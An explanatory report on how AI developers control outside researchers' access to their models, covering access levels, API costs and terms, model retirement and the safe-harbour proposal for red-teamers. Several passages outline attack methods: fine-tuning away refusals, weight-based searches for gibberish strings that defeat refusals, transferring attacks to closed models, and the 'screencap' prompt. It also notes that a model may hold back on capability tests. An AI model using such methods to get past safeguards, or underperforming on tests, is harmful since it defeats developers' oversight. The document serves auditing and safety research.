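# How AI developers decide which outside researchers may test their models

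## What access to a model means, and why researchers need it

Outside access to AI models lets people who do not work for a developer study what its models can do, how they fail and whether the developer's claims about them are accurate. University scientists, non-profit testing groups and government institutes all seek it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers of the strongest models decide who gets access, how much they get and on what terms. A developer's access regime is its set of rules for granting, limiting and withdrawing that access.

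Developers can set such rules because of where the models are kept. A language model is a program that computes its answers using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, change it or examine its internal workings. The leading developers keep the weights on their own servers, so customers send in questions and receive only the model's answers. A consumer group can buy a car from a dealer and crash-test it without the maker knowing, but researchers can test a closed model only through the developer's servers, where the developer can log their requests, replace the model partway through an experiment, or close their account. All testing of these models therefore requires the developer's permission, though accepting the terms of service is sometimes enough to get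 it.

### From the chat window to the weights

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much a model could help a novice break into a company's computer network. What they can learn depends on how they access the model.

The most limited form of access is the public chat window. A researcher can type a request for hacking help and see whether the model refuses, which shows how the finished product responds to one person asking in one way. An API, the paid interface through which a program sends requests, makes it practical to try ten thousand different wordings. Researchers need this volume to measure how often the refusal fails, because a person typing by hand will probably never see a failure that occurs once in two thousand tries.

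The next kind of access is control over sampling. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and then drawing one. Some interfaces show these probabilities and let the user adjust how random the draw is. Researchers can use the probabilities to estimate how close a model came to complying when it refused. The text alone doesn't show this, because a refusal that was 99% likely can read the same as one that was 55% likely.

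Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one's own choosing. It lets researchers test how easily a model's refusals can be removed, which they can't learn by talking to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training almost completely.

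Developers also hold versions of their models without safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests. Researchers can use these versions to measure how good a model is at breaking into networks. If a released model fails the same test, they can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. That difference matters a great deal if somebody later gets past the safeguards.

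If even this version fails the hacking test, it may have tried and failed, or it may have held back. Developers often hide or summarise the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Reading it can help researchers tell which happened, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

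Training checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saved at earlier stages of training. By comparing them, a researcher can see whether a skill grew steadily or appeared late, after a particular batch of data. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, an early proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), gave as an example a DeepMind study of how the game-playing program AlphaZero progressed.

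A researcher who has the model's weights can calculate which small change to an input would make the model most likely to comply, apply that change, and calculate again. This is how researchers find out whether some string of characters, gibberish to a human reader, stops the model from refusing. Casper and colleagues think a search without the weights would be very unlikely to find such strings.

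The last kind of access is to inside information about training and deployment. For example, researchers may need to know whether the exercises in the hacking test appeared in the training data, because the model could have remembered the answers instead of solving the exercises. They cannot determine this from the weights alone. Missing information of this kind has already led to a mistake in published work. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) describes an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to the developer's use of human ratings in training, then learned after publication, from several credible sources, that the developer had not trained that model in this way.

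The order only roughly follows depth of access. Someone who reads a raw chain of thought, or questions a version without safeguards, is still only sending inputs and reading outputs. Charnock and colleagues, who designed three grades of model access to fit the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, place both in the shallowest grade. A company can therefore show an outsider much more than its customers see without exposing the model's weights. The length of access also matters, and four days of deep access may be worth less than a month of modest access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside testers, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

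### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues sort access into four categories. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities of output tokens or some of its internal signals. White-box access gives the auditor the full system, including its weights and internal signals, and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, from source code and training data to the findings of the company's own tests, and an auditor could have it with or without white-box access.

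Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, since one bad answer is enough, but cannot rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to try and the auditor picks which ones to send. Their example is sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the person it is talking to. Suppose an auditor worries that the model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. From outside, the auditor can run many conversations and report only that no pandering turned up. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's internal signals. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not carry that information, and so cannot adjust its answers to match the user's politics.

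Testing a model only from the outside has other weaknesses. An auditor cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter blocked it. Models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match how they reached them. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. People developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, by using full access to an open model and then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

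Casper and colleagues conclude that anyone who publishes an audit should state what access the auditors had, because readers cannot interpret the audit otherwise. They also conclude that auditors need more access where the public needs closer scrutiny of a system. They argue that a weak audit can do harm by creating unwarranted trust in a system, and that the access companies allow early on may become what regulators later expect.

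The weakest part of the case for access is the argument from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The classifier in the sycophancy example shows that one method failed to find the user's politics, but a better method might find them. Casper and colleagues concede that such tools are imperfect, and one researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed was fairly confident that no interpretability method was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. The arguments from fine-tuning, from separating filter and model, and from inside information do not depend on interpretability improving, and they seem to provide most of the support.

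*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it carries fewer risks than deeper access, works on any kind of model and yields results faithful to how the system will behave in use. This is largely compatible with the other paper's claim that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and the 2024 defense ends with the question of when auditors need more. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, every outside audit of a leading model had been black-box. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues found that testers were still often limited to black-box access, sometimes with the chain of thought added.

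### Structured access

White-box audits carry a risk that the model's weights will leak. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors can work on a model without having a copy of it. The developer can run the auditor's code on its own servers and return the results, or it can give the auditor a mock model for building tests and then run those tests on the real model.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described a middle option between publishing an AI model and keeping it private, the two choices that early debate about release tended to consider. Under this option, people can use the model but never possess it. The developer must restrict what they can do with it and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that this works best through cloud services, because software on a user's own machine is much harder to control. The aim was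 to keep a model's dangerous abilities from becoming widely available while still letting people use the safe ones.

Commercial APIs work in much this way. The controls that keep a criminal from removing a model's safeguards also keep a scientist from studying what happens when someone does. GovAI's proposal addressed this with special logins that would give researchers deeper access than commercial users have. It did not settle what that access should include, a question Bucknall and Trager took up in 2023.

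One study examined 66 papers on AI safety published since 2020, recording how each team had reached the models it studied, and included interviews with 12 researchers. Company researchers wrote 37 of the papers and used their own organisation's models in 26 of them, while only one of the 18 papers by academics used a model built in-house. Ten of the academic papers used models that anyone could download, five used an API, and two mixed several routes. Access also varied by subject. None of the 19 papers on alignment, the attempt to make models behave as people intend, used an API, presumably because most of that work involves fine-tuning. Most of the papers that did use an API were evaluations, which test how a model behaves. The sample began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups and grew through the papers that cited them, so it probably overstates how much of the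 field works inside companies, but this bias is less likely to explain the difference in access between company and academic researchers.

The interviews revealed projects that never happened, which the numbers could not capture. Seven researchers, all academics, said access was a deciding factor in what they worked on. One described whole projects that a lab dropped in favour of others "to avoid the limitations." Eight complained that they knew too little about the models, sometimes not even which model they were using. But the interviewees also said that plain input-output testing was enough for much evaluation work, and that plenty of this work remained to be done. The depth of access researchers need therefore varies by field. Someone measuring how often a model gives dangerous advice may manage with an API for years, while someone studying why it does so needs more than that from the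 start.

Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build research APIs that offer output probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models for comparison, and more information about training. Old versions should also stay available so that others can repeat an experiment. Researchers who had earned more trust would get more sensitive access, and a board independent of the company's own research could decide who qualified. They admitted that it is hard to decide who should get which level of access and who counts as doing research.

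### The route that needs nobody's permission

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This removes most of the access problem, because researchers can fine-tune the model, inspect its internals, remove its safeguards and publish the results without applying for permission, and no company can take back a copy that is already on a university's computers. However, running or fine-tuning the largest open models takes expensive hardware, and one of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees had ruled it out for that reason. Researchers also don't get the training data when they download the weights.

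The larger limit is that the best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, and much of what worries people appears first in the most capable models. In 2023 one interviewee wanted to understand how models cope when a user says that x stands for some word and then uses x in its place. The largest closed models did this easily and the open ones struggled, so there was little point in studying how the open ones did it. Open models have long since caught up on that task, but the newest abilities still tend to appear first in closed models, whose internals outsiders cannot examine.

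Some findings about open models carry over to closed ones better than others. The attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 carried over well. But researchers can learn little about a stronger closed model's hacking skill by measuring an open model's. And to check a company's claim about its own filters and monitoring, someone has to test the company's product rather than an open model.

### Why developers hold back

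Developers have four main reasons for limiting access, and each of them describes a real risk.

The first reason developers limit access is the risk of misuse. A tester whose version lacks safeguards has a tool that would help with an actual cyberattack, and a tester who learns where the filters fail has information that criminals would pay for. The second reason is to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that outsiders can infer details of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and add that testers who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

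The third worry is copying by competitors. A rival can collect a strong model's answers and fine-tune a cheaper model on them, which transfers some of the ability at low cost. Bucknall and Trager point out that this requires only ordinary sampling, so the worry applies even to the shallowest access. The fourth is staff time. Staff have to negotiate terms, set up accounts, monitor the work and answer the testers' questions, often in the weeks before a release, when they are busiest.

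Casper and colleagues think that developers can reduce the risk of leaks to a level they already accept. Auditors can work in a secure room on the company's premises, bound by confidentiality contracts as financial auditors are. Nuclear facilities already admit outside inspectors, with the International Atomic Energy Agency sending more than 300 from about 80 countries. Employees may even pose a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire from one another. This argument is persuasive up to a point, but Casper and colleagues are unsure whether a company could hold outsiders to the rules as firmly as it holds its own staff. Charnock and colleagues, who are also optimistic, say that the most promising technical protections need to become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale. The four reasons are also harder to answer together, because secure rooms, monitored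 accounts and code review all take staff time, so protecting secrets this way worsens the problem of capacity.

Deeper access can also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a developer's reputation and possibly make it legally liable. No developer would give this as its reason for refusing. Casper and colleagues raise this motive and note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, asserted that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code. Outsiders usually cannot tell which motive is behind a given refusal. One rough test is whether the company accepts a safeguard that would address its stated reason. For example, a developer that says it fears leaks and offers researchers a supervised room is acting consistently with that fear. If it refuses the room too, it may be short of staff or may not want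 its model examined.

### What makes an evaluation independent

A company could give a tester full access and still compromise the test's independence by choosing the questions and editing the report. The AI Evaluator Forum, a body of outside evaluators, addressed this in AEF-1, a standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues whose first version dates from December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the minimum operating conditions that AEF-1 sets for outside evaluations. Evaluators need enough technical access for the property they are testing, which means at least the freedom to put any question to the model and ideally a view of its internals. They need enough computing power to explore and to repeat their tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope of the work, the methods and the presentation of the results, and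 they must be open about their methods. From here on, "independent evaluation" means one that meets these conditions.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators settle access rights before a review begins, because a developer could otherwise narrow them once the evaluators start to follow up on something worrying.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 can be used to judge a particular evaluation, but it presupposes that the evaluator already has access and doesn't address how they got it or whether it will last. A team that relies on free credits from a developer may run an excellent study but be unable to repeat it on the next model, because the developer can withdraw the credits. Adan and colleagues therefore count the ability to repeat tests and continue the work over time as part of independence.

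Critics often say that access favours groups with money or with friends in the companies. They conflate three questions that can have different answers for the same group.

A developer may give access to anyone with a credit card, only to applicants it has approved, or only to organisations it has invited. *Model access for third-parties*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns of a growing gap between the models a company's employees can use and those available to outside safety researchers. This gap matters partly because strong models do research work themselves, so researchers without access can't study these models or use them to help with their research.

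Even if a company treats every applicant alike, access to its model is of limited use to a laboratory that cannot pay for the tests. A doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that experiments through OpenAI's API get "pretty expensive" without free credits, especially when the results have to be statistically sound.

The terms of access can also affect whether researchers are free to publish unfavorable findings. A contract may give the developer a say over the text. Researchers can also face pressure without a contract. Adan and colleagues cite an argument by the researcher Meredith Whittaker that people who depend on a company's resources have reason to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. A professor with an ordinary account and a small budget may be freer to publish such findings than a well-funded group working inside the company, but will also see far less.

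## Testing through an ordinary API account

Most outside researchers get access to a model by becoming customers. In the countries Anthropic serves, they can open an account and use Claude through the API immediately, without contacting the company first, according to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*. Suppose a doctoral student opens accounts at both Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 to measure how often their models help someone who asks how to break into a company's network. Nobody at either company reads a research proposal or judges whether her question is worth asking. Her budget, country, identity papers and the general terms (the terms of service and usage policy that bind every customer) determine what she can do.

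### What a study costs

OpenAI and Anthropic sort API accounts into usage tiers, which set how much a customer may spend each month and how quickly she may send requests. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes three paid tiers, and a customer moves up when her total credit purchases reach a threshold. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company assigns tiers automatically, based on customers' usage history and account standing. New customers may start in an Evaluation tier with limits below the standard ones. According to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*, deposits and purchases do not move them up. The table gives the standard limits for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models.

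| Company | Tier | How a customer reaches it | Monthly spending cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI | Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI | Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |
| Anthropic | Start | Anthropic decides | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out |
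| Anthropic | Build | Anthropic decides | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million in, 300,000 out |
| Anthropic | Scale | Anthropic decides | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out |

Suppose the student sends GPT-6 Astra 10,000 requests of 500 tokens each, and each reply uses 1,500 tokens, including hidden reasoning, which OpenAI bills as output. LLM Reference, a site that lists model prices, gives $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Each request then costs 0.5 cents for input and 7.5 cents for output, so the study costs $800. Buying that much credit takes her past the $500 threshold for OpenAI's top tier, so no spending cap stops her. The 20 million tokens would take about 20 minutes even at the lowest paid tier's speed.

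She also has no waiting period. OpenAI's top tier used to require $1,000 in payments and a wait of at least 30 days after the first payment, according to an older table in *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, a thread on the company's developer forum.

But 10,000 requests is a small sample for rare failures. If the model's refusal fails once in 2,000 tries, she should expect about five failures. From five failures, she could conclude only that the true rate is probably between one in 6,000 and one in 860. To estimate the rate to within about 40% either way, she needs around 25 failures, which means 50,000 requests and $4,000. Testing a second model at the same price would cost another $4,000.

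Anthropic's spending cap could delay her. Once customers reach it, they can't use the API until the first day of the next month. If Fable cost as much per token as Astra and the student stayed in the Start tier, the $4,000 study would spread over eight calendar months. It would probably go faster, because she can request higher limits once she uses at least half of her current ones, but Anthropic decides whether she gets them. In October 2025 she could have raised her limits by buying credits, because Anthropic then moved customers to its fourth tier as soon as their credit purchases reached $400.

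Anthropic says the low starting limits help prevent fraud and abuse. A rule based on an account's record probably does stop a criminal with a stolen card better than a rule based on purchases, but OpenAI's thresholds are much easier for a student with a thesis deadline to plan around.

### Countries and identity checks

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where it offers its API. China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela and North Korea are not on it. OpenAI may suspend an account used from an unlisted country, and it blocks customers who pay with a card from one, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

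Anthropic also looks at ownership. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's ban to any organisation, wherever it operates, that companies from unsupported regions control, including through owning more than 50% of it. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that such firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models. These are serious reasons for refusing a large technology company, but they apply much less well to a safety researcher at a university in Tehran or Minsk who wants to know whether a model gives dangerous answers in Persian or Belarusian. A rule based on location treats both alike.

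Some features also require proof of identity. OpenAI introduced its checks in April 2025. Business Standard's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* reported that the company's aim was to reduce unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to developers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI to Require ID Verification for Businesses to Access Future AI Models* added that the checks were also meant to deter theft of intellectual property, and linked them to an earlier investigation into data extraction by a group connected to the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

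Under its current *API Organization Verification* rules, OpenAI may ask for verification before a customer can use certain models or features. A student needs a physical government ID from a supported country and perhaps a selfie; a student card is not accepted. Checks on an organisation can also involve its registration number, official documents and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a student who has verified her laboratory's account cannot verify her own. OpenAI does not manually override results or explain individual refusals, but people who fail keep the access they already had.

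Anthropic asks customers for identity documents when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. Customers who fail can have staff review their case by submitting the form in *Identity verification on Claude*.

Opening an account takes most students a few minutes, but the company then knows who is testing its model. A developer could in principle treat a known critic's requests differently, and the critic would have trouble noticing.

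### What the customer cannot see

OpenAI shows customers only summaries of the raw chain of thought, "for safety", according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. For the GPT-5 models, customers must be verified to see even the summaries. Users report in another forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that summaries sometimes come back empty. A summary may also leave out the signs that the model held back on the student's test.

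Output probabilities are mostly unavailable too. A request for them from a GPT-5 model returned an error message that they "are not supported with reasoning models", according to a user's post in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Users in the same thread did get some from GPT-5.1. GPT-6 Astra always reasons before it answers, so it probably doesn't return them either. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, Astra also doesn't accept a temperature setting while it reasons. Temperature is the usual control over how random a model's answers are.

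The student can partly make up for this by repeating each request. A request that the model refuses 55% of the time will almost certainly get through at least once in ten tries, while one that it refuses 99% of the time probably won't. Repetition also has the advantage of measuring what the model does after it has finished reasoning. But trying each request ten times raises the cost of her study from $800 to $8,000. OpenAI loses little by withholding this information, and the workaround favors researchers with more money.

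She has no such workaround for the filters, and a change to them halfway through her study would look like a change in the model. She can still report how the whole product behaved during the weeks she tested it, which is what most users care about, but she can't say much about the underlying model.

A researcher with an ordinary API account cannot fine-tune GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's documentation page for the model lists fine-tuning as unsupported. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its own API.

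### When the model disappears

Another researcher can check the student's results only while the model is still available. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw its Codex models, which wrote computer code. Around a hundred research papers had used them. After researchers protested, OpenAI kept the models available to those who applied through its research programme. Researchers could still repeat the experiments, but they now needed the company's approval to use models that had been open to any customer.

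Researchers still face this problem in 2026. By late November, Anthropic had marked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, or due for retirement, about 14 months after releasing it. A doctorate takes years, and peer review of a single paper can easily take a year. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, so later tests are at least possible. But outsiders can't query a preserved model unless Anthropic puts it back on a server, and keeping every old model running would tie up expensive chips.

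A model can also change while it is still available. OpenAI offers snapshots, fixed versions that keep a model's behaviour consistent. Its older o4-mini model had one with a date in its name, 2025-04-16, which a researcher could cite. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a single snapshot with no date. The student should therefore record the dates of her tests and keep every answer, because a later reader may not be able to tell from the model's name alone which version she tested.

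### What the terms forbid

Two teams read the companies' terms as they stood in November 2025. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) covers six chat services: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and DeepSeek. For each service, two people answered the team's 59 questions from its documents, which totalled 21 across the six services. The paired readers disagreed in 86 places. In 57 of these, one reader had recorded something that the other had not, which suggests the documents are hard to follow even for people paid to study them. A colleague with experience of legal terms settled each disagreement with the two readers.

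All the services except Gemini explicitly banned reverse engineering and jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). All except DeepSeek banned customers from training models on the outputs. That ban is aimed at competitors, but it could also apply to a student who uses Claude's answers to train a small program that recognises refusals. All six companies used automated filters without explaining how they worked. All six also reserved the right to change the service without notice, and to suspend or terminate the accounts of customers who broke the rules, but they did not say which violations would lead to which penalty. Anthropic's terms also listed degraded service as a penalty, without explaining what it meant. A researcher given that penalty might publish results about a worse product than the one other customers use.

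Pandit and colleagues also found that Mistral's terms barred customers from reporting a "serious incident" to an authority unless AI law required it. A researcher who discovered something dangerous would have good reason to make such a report. Neither team reports a clause requiring ordinary customers to show the company their findings before publication, which is an advantage over many negotiated arrangements.

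Pandit and colleagues took the perspective of a European consumer and left out the sections for businesses. API customers may fall under business terms, so the counts are only a guide to the student's position. Several of the companies have since revised their documents, but the team took a preliminary look at the new versions and found that several of the main problems remained.

The second study, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), considered researchers directly and compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. All five prohibited "platform abuse", which often included breaching a model's guardrails, so Google's customers may not be as free as the first study implies. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek prohibited using their models to compromise computer systems, the subject of the student's test. Anthropic and OpenAI also banned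 weapons development.

Other clauses affect more than security research. OpenAI prohibited classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, which is much of what computational social scientists do. It also required its "review and approval" for national security uses, but Davidson and colleagues found no link for requesting it. Anthropic banned systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Its rules on deceptive techniques could affect psychologists, who often mislead participants about an experiment's purpose and explain afterwards.

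Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit testing how easily guardrails fail. They propose a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives researchers a general exemption, even when it supports their work with free credits. OpenAI tells researchers in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* that its usage policy still applies to them, and that they can appeal if they think they were suspended by mistake.

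Anthropic acts when an organisation's requests reach certain "violation rate thresholds". If the rate is the share of requests that break the rules, the student is at a disadvantage, because nearly all of hers do. A business that sent the same 10,000 requests among several million ordinary ones would have a far lower rate. Anthropic offers two other routes. Researchers who study jailbreaks can apply to its bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws. Someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to start an internal approval process, after which the company labels the account as exempt.

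A peer-reviewed article, *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, questions whether restrictions of this kind have much practical effect. That may reassure researchers who fear a lawsuit, but it is less help to those who fear losing their account, because a company can close an account without going to court.

### Whether paying is the fairest way in

The case for using an ordinary account is strong because a student doesn't need a famous supervisor or a topic the company likes, and she pays the same published price as everyone else. If she studies sycophancy, political bias or wrong medical answers, she can probably finish her work and publish it without anyone at the company taking an interest. Much useful evaluation is of this kind.

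A $4,000 bill is more than many doctoral students could pay themselves. Free credits help some of them, but researchers in countries where the developer doesn't offer the service can't use it even if they have the money.

The student's hacking study could look like misuse to the company, because thousands of attempts to get hacking advice look the same whether a student or a gang makes them. A developer that ignored them would be negligent, so some caution about strangers is reasonable. But Anthropic's exemption for close collaborators supports the charge that access favours people with ties to the companies, since two researchers could run the same test and only the one with a friend on the staff would have permission. The companies already check customers' identities before unlocking some features. They could let any verified researcher apply for the same exemption by describing the study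 and agreeing to a time limit. Reading the applications would take staff time, though probably less than investigating the same accounts after the filters flagged them.

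## The proposal for a safe harbour for researchers

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) called on AI developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith and follow stated rules. The promise would cover researchers whether or not they knew anyone at the company. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter with the same request. Most of the paper's 23 authors worked at universities, but one, Reid Southen, was a film artist whose accounts the image company Midjourney had repeatedly closed.

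### The Midjourney bans

Southen has drawn concept art for films such as *The Hunger Games* and *The Matrix Resurrections*. In late 2023 he tried a new version of Midjourney's image generator and got a picture that closely resembled a still from *Joker*. He got similar results with other films and posted examples online. Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, according to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote about it the next day.

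The two men then worked together and in two weeks found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games. The one-word prompt "screencap" produced images that looked like film frames. Southen reported more results from a second account, and Midjourney banned that too. Marcus and Southen recount in *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* that he opened two more accounts to finish the project and lost both without refunds. Just before Christmas, the company apparently added a clause to its terms threatening legal action or a permanent ban against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. In another clause, it warned customers whose infringement cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You."

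Marcus and Southen believe Midjourney wanted to suppress their findings. The timing supports this view, although a customer who deliberately produces hundreds of infringing images is also a legal risk to the company.

Longpre and colleagues worry that AI companies will treat researchers the way social media platforms have. They cite a 2023 report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk would sue them. They argue that AI developers have even more control than the platforms, partly because outsiders can't see what the models tell other customers.

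### What seven developers offered

The paper compares seven developers' policies as of early 2024. It records whether each company had a public API, gave access to anything beyond final outputs, ran a programme for researchers, had a bug bounty for security flaws and offered a safe harbour. It also covers how openly each company enforced its usage policy. The table gives the main results.

| Developer and system | Access beyond final outputs | Safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its policy | Gives reasons for penalties | Has an appeals process |
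|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Probabilities of the five likeliest tokens | Security research and some academic safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | None | None listed | No | Partly | No |
| Anthropic, Claude 2 | None | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | None | None | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Downloadable weights | Security research only | No | No | No |
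| Midjourney, version 6 | None | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | None | No legal promise, but permission for stress tests | No | No | No |

These policies defined "security research" narrowly, as work on traditional flaws such as a way into another customer's account, so they did not protect a researcher who showed that a model would help people write malware.

Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promise gives little protection to someone whose findings could embarrass the company. OpenAI protected only security researchers until late January 2024. It then added academic work on model safety, after reading an early draft of the paper. Longpre and colleagues still found the new wording's scope ambiguous.

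The comparison covers companies' written policies, and their conduct could differ. For example, it lists Midjourney as having an appeals process, but the paper elsewhere cites Southen's case as one where a researcher had no opportunity to appeal. The paper is also inconsistent about Google, since its main text names Google among the companies with a safe harbour for security research.

### How well the argument holds up

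The argument starts from the companies' general terms, which are public and prohibit the jailbreaks and harmful requests that a safety test has to include. Davidson and colleagues found much the same in the terms of late 2025. But Longpre and colleagues themselves say that enforcement is often lax, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists several published studies in which researchers attacked ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Bard without apparent trouble. That list can't include studies that researchers were too nervous to start.

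Longpre and colleagues also argue that enforcement against abusers affects researchers testing the models. This is plausible because both groups send the same requests, but there is little public evidence. Longpre and colleagues know of accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended during public interest research, most often at Midjourney. They withhold most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't judge how common the suspensions were or what prompted them. The Copyright Office describes one published case, in which a team studying jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated failed attempts led to account suspension.

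Southen's case is the best documented, but it is a poor example of a company mistaking a tester for an abuser. He had posted his results publicly, and if he is right about the motive, Midjourney knew what he was doing and banned him for it.

Finally, Longpre and colleagues argue that a company may favour researchers who share its values. Anyone who wants explicit permission has to apply to a programme the company runs, so the company chooses its own critics. Applicants it turns down can give up the study or break the terms and risk their accounts. Even if nobody at the company intends it, this narrows the range of people who test the models, and so the range of problems they look for. The paper compares this arrangement to financial auditing, where auditors who are not independent of the companies they audit have well-known conflicts of interest.

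Documents and earlier research support the claims that companies generally select the participants and that their programmes often fail to tell applicants they have been rejected. The evidence that they choose unfairly is weaker, as it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. These researchers had a "strong impression" that knowing people at OpenAI helped applicants get in, and said that those without connections might never hear back. The authors admit that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who avoided safety research altogether. They also suggest that some applicants heard nothing simply because the companies had assigned too few people to a backlog of applications.

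These impressions are about contacts, and Anthropic's documented exemption for close collaborators is better evidence on that point. The paper gives no example of a company rejecting someone for their views. Showing that this happens would require a list of applicants with the decision on each, their ties to staff and their past criticism of the company.

A company can also end up with friendlier critics without selecting for them. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre said that researchers may worry about hurting their chances of a job at the companies they test. The paper adds that some may choose milder subjects, such as attacks that produce text rather than shocking images, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. Selecting researchers more fairly would do little to ease their worry about future jobs.

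### A promise not to sue and a promise not to ban

The open letter, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), asked for legal protection and for fairer access, with companies "using independent reviewers to moderate researchers' evaluation applications." The paper turns these requests into template commitments that a company could adopt.

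Under the legal commitment, a company would promise not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American anti-hacking law that lets companies sue people who access a computer without permission. It would also waive the parts of its terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

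In return for protection, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and avoid disrupting the service. They would usually keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. The protection would cover tests for anything the company's usage policy forbids, including bias and hate speech. The company could not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

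A company can promise not to bring its own legal claims, but it can't protect a researcher from prosecution. This matters for image generators because producing certain images is a crime in some countries, even to test a filter. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidelines and, where appropriate, protections of their own. The US Department of Justice set a precedent in 2022 with a policy that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research.

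A researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose her account, so the second commitment deals with bans. The company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would not restrict a study because it might hurt the company's interests.

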